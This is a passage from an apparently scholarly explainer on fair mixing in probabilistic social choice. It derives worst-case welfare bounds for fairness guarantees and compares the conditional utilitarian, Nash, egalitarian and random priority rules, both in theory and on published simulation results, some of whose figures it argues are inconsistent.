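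The efficiency factor is never below the welfare ratio, because multiplying everyone's utility by at least t also multiplies the total by at least t.

### A profile where everyone likes one outcome

Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, studied how much a fairness condition can reduce total utility. For each profile, they take the mixture with the highest total utility among those that satisfy the condition, then look for the profile where this mixture has the lowest welfare ratio. They prove that, for some profiles with m outcomes, every mixture that satisfies individual fair share has a welfare ratio of at most 2/√m.

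In a small example with five outcomes and six agents, two agents like only the first outcome, and each of the other four likes only one outcome of her own. Individual fair share requires each of these four outcomes to have probability at least 1/6, which leaves at most 1/3 for the first. The total utility is then at most 2 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/6 = 4/3. Choosing the first outcome with certainty would give a total of 2, so individual fair share allows at most 2/3 of the maximum total utility.

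Every mixture of the five outcomes is efficient, because each agent likes only one outcome and giving it more probability takes some away from another outcome's supporters. The loss in total utility comes entirely from giving probability to the four outcomes that each please one person, rather than to the outcome that pleases two.

The general proof replaces the two agents with k agents and the four with k².

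1. There are k² + k agents and k² + 1 outcomes. Individual fair share gives each of the k² personal outcomes at least 1/(k² + k), which leaves at most 1/(k + 1) for the first outcome.
2. The total is highest when the first outcome gets all of this. Its k supporters then have k/(k + 1) between them, and so do the other k² agents.
3. The total is therefore at most 2k/(k + 1), compared with a possible k. The ratio is at most 2/(k + 1).
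4. For any other number of outcomes m, choose k so that m lies between k² + 1 and (k + 1)², and add outcomes that nobody likes. Since √m is at most k + 1, the ratio is at most 2/√m.

The bound is 0.2 for 100 outcomes and 0.89 for five. The second figure is well above the 2/3 in the example, so the bound is far from exact when there are few outcomes. The ratio can also be lower than 2/3. If a third agent also likes the first outcome, the total is at most 13/7 out of 3, and the ratio falls to 0.62.

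Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, sharpened the bound to 2/(√m + 1) in a different model. Their agents report an ideal division of the budget, and an agent's utility is the overlap between her ideal and the actual division. For someone who wants the whole budget to go to one outcome, the overlap is that outcome's share, so the two models agree on profiles where each agent likes only one outcome. They differ on other profiles. If everything goes to a, an agent whose ideal is half for a and half for b gets 1/2, whereas an agent who likes both a and b in the dichotomous model gets 1.

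When m is a perfect square, individual fair share alone gives the sharper bound. We let √m + 1 agents like the first outcome and give each of the other outcomes one supporter. With nine outcomes, four agents like the first and eight agents each like a different one of the others. Each of those eight outcomes must get probability at least 1/12, so the first gets at most 1/3. The total utility is then at most 4 × 1/3 + 8 × 1/12 = 2, which is half of the 4 possible without fair shares.

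### Why stronger guarantees need not cost more

Group guarantees rule out more mixtures than individual ones, but in the profiles above they do not lower the maximum total utility any further, because the best mixture under individual fair share already gives each outcome its proportional share. Average fair share also gives a lower bound on total utility. It guarantees any s agents who all like the same outcome an average utility of at least s/n, and we can divide the whole electorate into such groups.

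1. Take the most popular outcome and call the number of its supporters a₁. Their average utility is at least a₁/n, so their total is at least a₁²/n.
2. Set these agents aside. Among the rest, find the outcome with the most remaining supporters, and call their number a₂. Their total is at least a₂²/n. Continue until every agent belongs to a group.
3. The total utility is at least (a₁² + a₂² + …)/n, and the largest possible total is a₁. The welfare ratio is therefore at least (a₁² + a₂² + …)/(n × a₁).
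4. There are at most m − 1 groups after the first. For a given number of agents in them, the sum of their squares is smallest when these groups are equal. If they have s times as many members in all as the first group, the ratio is at least (1 + s²/(m − 1))/(1 + s).
5. This is smallest when s = √m − 1, where it equals 2/(√m + 1).

Michorzewski and colleagues state the result as the slightly weaker 2/√m − 2/m, but their algebra gives 2/(√m + 1). This lower bound equals the sharper upper bound, so neither can be improved for average fair share.

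| Outcomes | Floor as stated, 2/√m − 2/m | Exact value, 2/(√m + 1) | Cap as stated, 2/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The first step also shows that the supporters of the most popular outcome alone keep the ratio at a₁/n or more. So if half the agents like the same outcome, average fair share preserves at least half the maximum total utility. Heavy losses can occur only when the largest group is a small fraction of the agents but still much larger than any other group.

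The same squares also bound the ratio in terms of the number of agents. Every group after the first has at least one member, so the squares of those groups' sizes sum to at least n − a₁. The ratio is then at least a₁/n + 1/a₁ − 1/n, which is never below 2/√n − 1/n. For 100 agents this bound is 0.19, and the ratio equals it when ten agents like one outcome and the other 90 each like a different one of their own.

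Similar square roots appear in related problems. *Temporal Elections* (2024) obtains the guarantee 2/√n − 1/n for groups that must choose one project at each time step. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (2025) reports that the best guarantee of any proportional rule for committees with k seats is about 2/√k.

Core fair share also guarantees a minimum total utility, but the known bound is only half as large, at 1/√m − 1/m. If s agents all like an outcome, at least one of them must have a utility of at least s/n, since otherwise they could all gain by putting their combined s/n of the probability on that outcome. Setting that agent aside and repeating the argument until none remain shows that the group's average utility is at least (s + 1)/(2n). This is about half of what average fair share guarantees, as under the maximum payment rule.

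Group fair share ensures much less total utility. Suppose ten agents all like a, and each also likes one outcome that no one else likes. Giving each of these personal outcomes probability 1/10 satisfies group fair share, but it produces a total of 1, while a alone would produce 10. Putting all the probability on a also satisfies the condition, so group fair share permits a low total without requiring one. To avoid a low total, a rule that meets the condition needs some other way to coordinate how people's shares are used.

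The maximum payment rule forms the same groups as the proof, so its total utility is also at least (a₁² + a₂² + …)/n. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* uses this bound to limit the rule's inefficiency when there are few outcomes. With ten outcomes, the paper's formula implies that no other mixture can multiply everyone's utility by more than 2.3, and the exact value lowers this limit to 2.1. A fourfold loss is impossible with fewer than 49 outcomes, however many agents there are.

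### The conditional utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules

The Nash rule satisfies average fair share, so its welfare ratio is always at least 2/(√m + 1). Aziz and colleagues, in their article on approximate strategyproofness, cite its nearly optimal guarantee for total utility as one argument for the rule.

The conditional utilitarian rule violates average fair share, but its total utility is never below the Nash rule's. Its mixture has the highest total utility of all mixtures in which each agent assigns her 1/n of the probability to outcomes she likes, and Brandl and colleagues prove in *Funding public projects* that the Nash mixture is one of these. The two totals are equal only if the Nash mixture can also be produced by each agent assigning her whole share to the most popular of the outcomes she likes, as in the five-agent example.

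The conditional utilitarian rule therefore has the same lower bound of 2/(√m + 1), where m is the number of outcomes, and this bound also applies to its efficiency factor. The cube-root bound on that factor falls to 0.03 for a million agents, but with ten outcomes the factor is at least 0.48.

Michorzewski and colleagues compare the rules on a profile of four agents with the like-sets {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}. Outcome a has three supporters, while b, c and d have two each.

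| Rule | Share of a | Shares of b, c and d, each | Utility of agents 1 to 3 | Utility of agent 4 | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 92% |
| Nash | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 88% |
| Egalitarian | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 80% |

With four agents, every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient, so the rules differ only in how much total utility they give up for agent 4. Moving 0.01 of probability from a to the other outcomes lowers total utility by 0.01. The uncoordinated equal shares rule reaches about 79% of the maximum total utility, because the first three agents spend half their shares on outcomes less popular than a. The paper's figure gives 66% for this rule, which doesn't match the shares shown beside it.

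The egalitarian rule, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, has a much weaker guarantee of 1/m of the maximum total utility. Giving all m outcomes equal shares would give everyone a utility of at least 1/m, so the egalitarian rule must also give everyone at least 1/m. The total for n people is then at least n/m, and no total can exceed n.

The egalitarian rule can come arbitrarily close to this bound because the probabilities it assigns do not depend on how many people want the same thing. Suppose 96 agents like one outcome and four others each like only their own. The egalitarian rule gives each of the five outcomes a probability of one fifth, for a total utility of 20 out of a possible 96, or 21%. The Nash and conditional utilitarian rules give the popular outcome a probability of 96% and achieve 96% of the possible total.

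Uncoordinated equal shares also does worse than the Nash rule in large problems. Michorzewski and colleagues construct profiles where its ratio is at most about 3/m^(2/3). For 1,000 outcomes, this is 0.03, half of what the Nash rule guarantees. Under both rules, agents' shares of probability go only to outcomes they like, so the difference comes from coordination.

However, a rule can have a good guarantee for total utility without being fair. *Point voting*, which funds each outcome in proportion to its number of supporters, also guarantees at least 2/(√m + 1), because its total is again a sum of squares divided by a sum. But it violates even individual fair share. If three agents like {a, b, c}, {d} and {e}, each outcome gets a fifth. The second and third agents then get less than their fair share of a third, because the first agent approved more outcomes.

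### Between the utilitarian and Nash rules

A group willing to accept weaker protection in return for a higher total could maximise h(U₁) + … + h(Uₙ), where h is a function that curves less than the logarithm. Powers of utility are convenient because an exponent of 1 gives the utilitarian rule, and the rule approaches the Nash rule as the exponent approaches 0.

Michorzewski and colleagues prove two bounds for this family. One is the average utility guaranteed to a fraction g of the agents if they all like the same outcome. The other is a lower bound on the welfare ratio, and this bound shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. The last two columns show the rules' results for the profile where two of six agents like the first outcome.

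| Function h(U) | Guaranteed average for a fraction g | Floor shrinks in proportion to | First outcome's share with six agents | Welfare ratio with six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln U (Nash) | g | m^(−1/2) | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| √U | g² | m^(−1/3) | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| U^(2/3) | g³ | m^(−1/4) | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| U (utilitarian) | None | Always 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The weaker guarantees favour large groups. Under the square-root rule, agents who like a common outcome are guaranteed an average utility of 0.81 if they make up 90% of all agents, but only 0.01 if they make up 10%. In the six-agent profile, each agent with an outcome of her own gets 1/8, less than her individual fair share of 1/6. The cap on the ratio under individual fair share therefore does not apply to these rules.

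The group guarantee follows from an optimality condition like the Nash rule's. At the maximum, for any outcome, the sum of h′(Uᵢ) over the agents who like it is at most the sum of h′(Uᵢ) × Uᵢ over all agents. For the square root, h′(U) is 1/(2√U), so the second sum is at most n/2. If s agents like the outcome, their average value of 1/√Uᵢ is therefore at most n/s. Since 1/√U is convex, their average utility is at least (s/n)².

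For the floor, let A be the number of supporters of the most popular outcome and κ the ratio we want to guarantee.

1. If these supporters have an average utility of at least κ, the total is at least κA, and we are done.
2. Otherwise, an additional share for their outcome would be worth at least A × h′(κ) to the sum being maximised. Any outcome that receives a share must be worth at least as much.
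3. If an outcome's share is above 1/(2m), so is the utility of each of its supporters, and each of them contributes less than h′(1/(2m)). The outcome therefore needs many supporters. We choose κ so that it needs at least 2κA.
4. Outcomes with fewer supporters get at most 1/(2m) each, or half the total together. The other half goes to outcomes with at least 2κA supporters, so total utility is again at least κA.

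For the square root, this gives κ = 1/(2m^(1/3)). Because the constant is poor, the bound exceeds the Nash rule's exact guarantee only when there are more than about 3,700 outcomes. The square root can do much better than its bound in some profiles. For example, the worst case for the Nash rule with 100 outcomes has 11 agents who like only one outcome and 99 others who each like only a different outcome of their own. The Nash rule has a ratio of 0.18 there and the square root has 0.59, but the 99 agents get only half their individual fair shares under the square root.

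Another compromise is to average two rules, which improves some of the worst-case bounds. If half the probability follows the utilitarian rule and half the Nash rule, the welfare ratio is at least 1/2 for any number of outcomes. If a fraction g of the agents all like some outcome, their average utility is still at least g/2, which is more than g² when g is below 1/2. However, averaging two efficient mixtures can give an inefficient one, whereas maximising a sum of powers always gives an efficient mixture.

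### Counting only the worst-off agent

*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* measures the loss in the lowest utility instead of the total. It divides the worst-off agent's utility by the highest level that every agent could reach at once. Individual fair share causes no loss by this measure, because the egalitarian mixture satisfies it. But unanimous fair share, and every stronger guarantee, can limit this ratio to 2/n. If n − 1 agents like only a and one likes only b, an even split gives everyone 1/2, while unanimous fair share limits b's share to 1/n.

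On this measure, random priority does better in the worst case than the conditional utilitarian rule. Its guarantee is exactly 2/n.

- If no mixture can give everyone more than 1/2, the 1/n that each agent gets by coming first is enough for a ratio of 2/n.
- If some mixture can, every two agents must like a common outcome, since two agents with nothing in common cannot both have more than half. The second agent in the order then always gets an outcome she likes too. Each agent comes first or second with probability 2/n, so everyone gets at least that much.

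The Nash rule guarantees at least 2/n − 1/n², which is almost as good, but the conditional utilitarian rule guarantees only about 1/n. In the paper's example with 11 agents, the first ten like outcome z and agent 11 does not. For each of the 45 pairs among the first ten, there is also an outcome that everyone except that pair likes, including agent 11.

Outcome z has ten supporters and every other outcome has nine, so the conditional utilitarian rule gives z a share of 10/11. The resulting mixture reaches 99% of the largest possible total utility but gives agent 11 a utility of 1/11. Giving z a share of 1/6 and dividing the rest equally among the pair outcomes would raise her utility to 5/6, the same as everyone else's, and still reach 92% of the largest total. The Nash rule's mixture lies between these two, with 95% of the largest total and a utility of 0.45 for agent 11.

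## How large are the losses in simulated small populations?

The worst cases for waste and for total utility depend on carefully arranged patterns of likes, which few real groups would have. Researchers test the rules on less contrived profiles by drawing like-sets at random. In these simulations, the conditional utilitarian rule averages more than 90% of the largest possible total utility. A rule can fall short of the largest total without wasting anything, so the shortfall is only an upper limit on waste.

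### One hundred profiles of each size

Aziz and colleagues tested four rules in the 2017 preprint of *Fair mixing*. They set the number of agents and the number of outcomes separately to 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20, and drew 100 random profiles for each of the 36 combinations. For each rule and combination, they recorded the average and the lowest welfare ratio. They tested random priority only with up to ten agents, because its exact shares take too long to compute for larger groups.

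According to the preprint, the profiles follow the *impartial culture*, a term it does not define. The term usually means that each agent's ballot is drawn independently, with every possible ballot equally likely. With likes and dislikes, this amounts to tossing a fair coin for each outcome and starting again if the agent likes none.

| Rule | Agents | Average ratio, from the worst size to the best | Lowest ratio in any profile | Can the rule be wasteful? |
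|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 3 to 20 | 0.914 to 0.995 | 0.733 | Yes |
| Random priority | 3 to 10 | 0.884 to 0.993 | 0.700 | Yes |
| Nash | 3 to 20 | 0.877 to 0.976 | 0.695 | No |
| Egalitarian | 3 to 20 | 0.748 to 0.933 | 0.363 | No |

In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, Aziz and colleagues keep the preprint's conclusion that the average inefficiency of the conditional utilitarian rule is low in numerical experiments with few agents.

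The two strategyproof rules do about equally well with three agents, but random priority falls behind as the group grows. With ten agents, its ratio averages 0.89 over the six numbers of outcomes, compared with 0.95 for the conditional utilitarian rule. The conditional utilitarian rule's average with ten agents rises from 0.92 for three outcomes to 0.965 for twenty, probably because an agent who likes more outcomes has a better chance of liking one of the most popular ones. Random priority's average stays between 0.88 and 0.90.

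### Low ratios without waste

Since the efficiency factor is never below the welfare ratio, the conditional utilitarian rule has an average efficiency factor of at least 0.914 for every size in the simulations. Moulin summarises the experiments by calling the rule "more than 90% efficient". This is right for the averages, but the experiments do not show that it holds for every profile.

Waste is impossible with three agents, but the lowest ratio of achieved to maximum total utility is still 0.8333 for both the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority, whatever the number of outcomes. This happens when two agents like only a and the third likes only b. Both rules then choose a with probability two thirds and b with probability one third. Total utility is 5/3 out of a possible 2, entirely because the third agent receives a fair share.

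Both rules have their lowest averages with three outcomes, where waste is also impossible, so none of the shortfall there is waste. The conditional utilitarian rule's lowest average is 0.914, with seven agents, and random priority's is 0.884, with ten agents. The Nash and egalitarian rules are efficient in all profiles, so none of their shortfall is waste either.

The conditional utilitarian rule's lowest ratio, 0.733, occurs with five agents and five outcomes. In one profile that produces it, three agents like only outcome a, and the other two each like only an outcome of their own. The rule gives a probability of 0.6 to a and 0.2 to each of the other two liked outcomes. Total utility is 2.2 out of a possible 3, and again no agent could gain without another losing.

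For such small groups, the worst-case theorem gives better information about waste than the lowest simulated ratios do. A ratio of 0.733 alone would allow everyone's utility to rise by 36%, but the theorem guarantees an efficiency factor of at least 0.93 for five agents, so everyone could gain at most about 8%. With ten agents, the guarantee is 0.85 and the lowest simulated ratio is 0.80. The lowest ratios exceed the guarantee only for 15 and 20 agents, and another hundred profiles could include one with a lower ratio.

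### Figures that conflict with the theorems

With five agents and five outcomes, Aziz and colleagues report a lowest ratio of 0.778 for the Nash rule and 0.733 for the conditional utilitarian rule. They must have drawn a different set of 100 random profiles for each rule, because the Nash rule's total utility is never higher than the conditional utilitarian rule's on the same profile.

With three agents, the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority always have the same total utility. It is 5/6 of the maximum if two agents like some outcome in common and the third likes nothing that either of them likes. In every other case it equals the maximum. We can therefore work out from each average ratio how many of the 100 profiles had an isolated third agent.

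| Outcomes | Conditional utilitarian runs | Random priority runs | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 31 | 21 |
| 5 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| 7 | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 0.02 |

The first two columns of counts would be identical if both rules had been run on the same profiles. If three agents each tossed a coin for every one of 20 outcomes to decide whether they liked it, one of them would be isolated in about one in 4,000 profiles. The last column shows that this happened in seven of 200. The simulated agents had less in common than coin tosses would produce, so Aziz and colleagues probably drew the like-sets in some other way.

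Using separate profiles adds noise to the comparison between rules. With three agents, the averages of the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority differ by up to 0.017, although the true difference is zero. With ten agents, the conditional utilitarian rule averages 0.036 to 0.065 higher for every number of outcomes. Gaps that large and always in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are consistent with the proof that random priority never has the higher total.

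Some of the figures for the other two rules are impossible. With three agents, all three rules give a ratio of either 5/6 or 1, provided the Nash mixture is exact. But the preprint's lowest Nash ratios for three agents fall from 0.831 with three outcomes to 0.715 with twenty. Nash mixtures usually have to be approximated, and a solver that stopped early could have left small shares on dominated outcomes, which would also explain why the error grows with the number of outcomes.

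The egalitarian figures are further off. Suppose the most popular outcome has P supporters among n agents. If we give equal shares to this outcome and to one liked outcome for each of the other agents, everyone gets at least 1/(n − P + 1). The egalitarian rule must also give everyone at least this much, so its total is at least n/(n − P + 1), out of a possible P. The ratio is therefore at least

n/(P × (n − P + 1)).

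This is never below 3/4 for three agents or 7/16 (about 0.44) for seven. But the preprint reports a minimum of 0.374 for three agents and 20 outcomes, and 0.363 for seven agents and seven outcomes. Eleven of its 36 egalitarian minimums are below the bound. The bound holds for any mixture that maximises the lowest utility, so a solver that did only this and skipped the later rounds would not explain these results.

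The averages are also affected. With three agents, an isolated agent lowers the ratio by a quarter under the egalitarian rule and by a sixth under the other rules. If three or four profiles in a hundred have such an agent, as in the runs with 20 outcomes, the egalitarian average should be about 0.99, but the preprint gives 0.841. The egalitarian rule does lose more total utility than the others in many profiles, but these tables overstate the difference, at least for the smallest groups.

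### Larger electorates with more structure

Michorzewski and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations to measure the price of fairness. They tested 224 combinations of 2 to 100 outcomes and 10 to 1,000 agents, and drew 500 profiles for each combination from each of three models. In all three models, each agent i first draws a number kᵢ between 1 and the number of outcomes m, with every number equally likely.

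- In the *random* model, the agent likes each outcome with probability kᵢ/m, independently of the rest. An agent who ends up with no likes gets one outcome at random. The paper also calls this the impartial culture, but it produces many more very short and very long like-sets than coin tosses do.
- In the *spatial* model, agents and outcomes are random points in a square, and each agent likes the kᵢ outcomes closest to her.
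- In the *Mallows* model, there are three random reference rankings. Each agent picks one of them at random, draws a ranking that tends to resemble it, and likes the top kᵢ outcomes. The paper does not say how strong the resemblance is.

The spatial model resembles a city whose residents want facilities near their homes, and the Mallows model resembles an electorate whose opinions fall into three broad groups.

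The paper prints figures for 1,000 agents. Each entry below gives the average welfare ratio, followed by the lowest ratio among the 500 profiles.

| Rule | Spatial, 10 outcomes | Spatial, 50 outcomes | Random, 10 outcomes | Random, 50 outcomes | Mallows, 10 outcomes | Mallows, 50 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.93 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
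| Nash | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.86 |
| Point voting | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.78 / 0.61 |
| Uncoordinated equal shares | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| Egalitarian | 0.72 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.54 |

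Here every rule was applied to the same profiles, and the conditional utilitarian rule has the highest ratio in every column. The theorems already imply this for the comparison with the Nash rule. The conditional utilitarian rule's lowest ratio is 0.70, in a profile with 50 outcomes, for which the worst-case guarantee is 0.25. Michorzewski and colleagues state in the text that the rule averages at least 96% in all three models, but their table gives 92% and 93% for the spatial model.

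The random model is a weak test of any rule because it makes all outcomes almost equally popular. With ten outcomes and 1,000 agents, an outcome has 550 supporters on average, and the most popular has only about 570. Giving all ten outcomes equal shares would therefore reach about 96% of the largest total, so it is unsurprising that even the egalitarian rule reaches 97%.

In the spatial model, neighbours tend to like the same outcomes, and people in opposite corners have little in common. A central outcome may be the most popular, but people who like only outcomes near their own corner must still get their shares. With ten outcomes, the Nash rule loses an average of 14% of the largest total, compared with 3% in the random model. The top two rules rank the same in both models, but the loss varies by a factor of four or five. That is not a small difference for a group choosing a rule, although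 Michorzewski and colleagues conclude that the price of fairness differs little between the models.

Total utility is 6 to 8 percentage points lower under the Nash rule than under the conditional utilitarian rule in the spatial model, and 6 points lower in the Mallows model. This is roughly the loss from the Nash rule's stronger protection of groups.

### Single-minded agents prevent waste

If an agent likes only one outcome, no improvement can reduce that outcome's share, because the agent would be worse off. If every outcome has such a supporter, no share can fall, so every mixture is efficient. Waste among undominated outcomes therefore requires at least two outcomes that each have a positive share and no such supporter.

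Waste is very unlikely in some large random electorates. With 1,000 agents and ten outcomes in the random model, each outcome has about 13 single-minded supporters on average, and the chance that any of the ten has none is about one in 50,000. So the 1% of total utility that the conditional utilitarian rule loses in this case is almost never waste. In the spatial model with ten outcomes, about 100 agents like only the outcome closest to them, so most outcomes have several single-minded supporters.

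More waste is possible with 50 outcomes. Only about 20 of the 1,000 agents in the spatial model like only one outcome, so typically at least 30 outcomes have no supporter who likes nothing else. But the welfare ratio averages 0.93, so the efficiency factor also averages at least 0.93. The lowest welfare ratio is 0.70, so no mixture could have raised everyone's utility by more than 43% in any of the 500 profiles.

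The losses also depend on placing agents and outcomes in two dimensions. If they were points on a line, each agent's kᵢ closest outcomes would be consecutive, and the conditional utilitarian rule would always be efficient. It would still lose some total utility by giving agents at both ends their shares.

### Votes on real budgets

Random models leave out much of what shapes real votes, such as campaigns, neighbourhoods and projects that almost everybody wants. There is little evidence from real votes. Aziz and colleagues cite *The core of the participatory budgeting problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016), which found that core outcomes, to which no group has a valid objection, often coincide with welfare-maximising ones in certain participatory budgeting datasets. In those cases, protecting groups reduced total utility little or not at all.

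That result does not carry over directly to fair mixing. When a voter's utility is the total share of the outcomes they like, only mixtures of the most popular outcomes maximise total utility, but a core mixture must give everyone something. A mixture can do both only if every voter likes at least one of the most popular outcomes, which is a demanding condition in a large city. Both aims are easier to satisfy when each project has a limited cost, because even a purely utilitarian budget then has money left for less popular projects. Fain and colleagues also allow voters to value some projects more than others.

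Later simulations focus on particular uses. *Participatory Funding Coordination* (2021) simulates people who share a house and people who crowdfund projects. It compares the rules' average and worst results with the highest achievable total utility and with the highest utility that the worst-off person could reach. An efficient rule can fall short by either measure, so these percentages are no better than the earlier ones at separating waste from utility given up for fairness.

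### Testing for waste directly

Aziz and colleagues chose the welfare ratio because they considered the degree of inefficiency difficult to evaluate for a given mixture. But the check for waste and the efficiency factor are both linear programmes, which are small with 20 agents and 20 outcomes, so inefficiency could be tested directly.

1. Draw each profile once and apply all the rules to it.
2. For each mixture, find the largest total utility that any mixture can reach without making an agent worse off. The increase over the present total is the waste.
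3. Compute the efficiency factor as well.
4. Report how often there is waste and how large it is, separately from the rest of the shortfall.

In the five-agent example, with like-sets {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, the largest possible total is 3. Step 2 would divide the shortfall like this:

| Rule | Total utility | Largest total without hurting anyone | Waste | Rest of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
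| Conditional utilitarian | 2.60 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random priority | 2.47 | 2.63 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Nash | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

A quarter of the conditional utilitarian rule's shortfall is waste, while none of the Nash rule's shortfall is. Applying the test to the Nash and egalitarian rules would also help check the software, since any waste the test found there would have to be a numerical error.

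The test could also include random priority for larger groups. Random priority gives every undominated outcome a positive share, so it is wasteful exactly when equal shares for all undominated outcomes are wasteful. We can check this without going through any orders of the agents, but measuring the size of the waste still requires random priority's actual shares or an estimate of them.

The smallest problems where waste is possible have five agents and four outcomes, and we can count their wasteful profiles by hand. Waste requires two outcomes, say c and d, to lose share and the other two, a and b, to gain it. Since a does not dominate c, some supporter of c dislikes a. She must like b and dislike d, or she would lose from the change, so her like-set is {b, c}. By the same reasoning, the like-sets {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d} must also occur. The fifth agent must be the one who gains, so she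 likes more of a and b than of c and d. Her like-set is {a}, {b}, {a, b}, {a, b, c} or {a, b, d}.

Four outcomes can be split into two pairs in three ways, either pair can be the one that gains, the fifth agent can have any of five like-sets, and the five agents' like-sets can be assigned in 120 ways. That makes 3,600 of the 15⁵ = 759,375 profiles, so random priority is wasteful 0.47% of the time if all like-sets are equally likely. The conditional utilitarian rule is wasteful only in the 1,440 profiles (0.19%) where the fifth agent likes a single outcome. In the other profiles, a and b have enough support to keep c, d or both from getting a share.

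The efficiency factor is 1 in all of these profiles, as in the five-agent example, so a simulation that recorded only this factor would show none of the waste.

These frequencies are for one small problem size, and they may not rise or fall steadily as problems grow. More outcomes create more ways to waste, but they also make it more likely that everyone likes the same outcome, which rules out waste. If coin tosses decide which of 20 outcomes each agent likes, the chance that all agents have at least one liked outcome in common is about 47% with five agents and 2% with ten. In 2024, Moulin listed as open questions how often random priority and the conditional utilitarian rule are efficient under the impartial culture, and how inefficient they are on average. A simulation could estimate both, but it would need many more than 100 profiles of each size. With five agents and four outcomes, a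 sample of 100 has only about a one-in-six chance of including any profile where the conditional utilitarian rule is wasteful.
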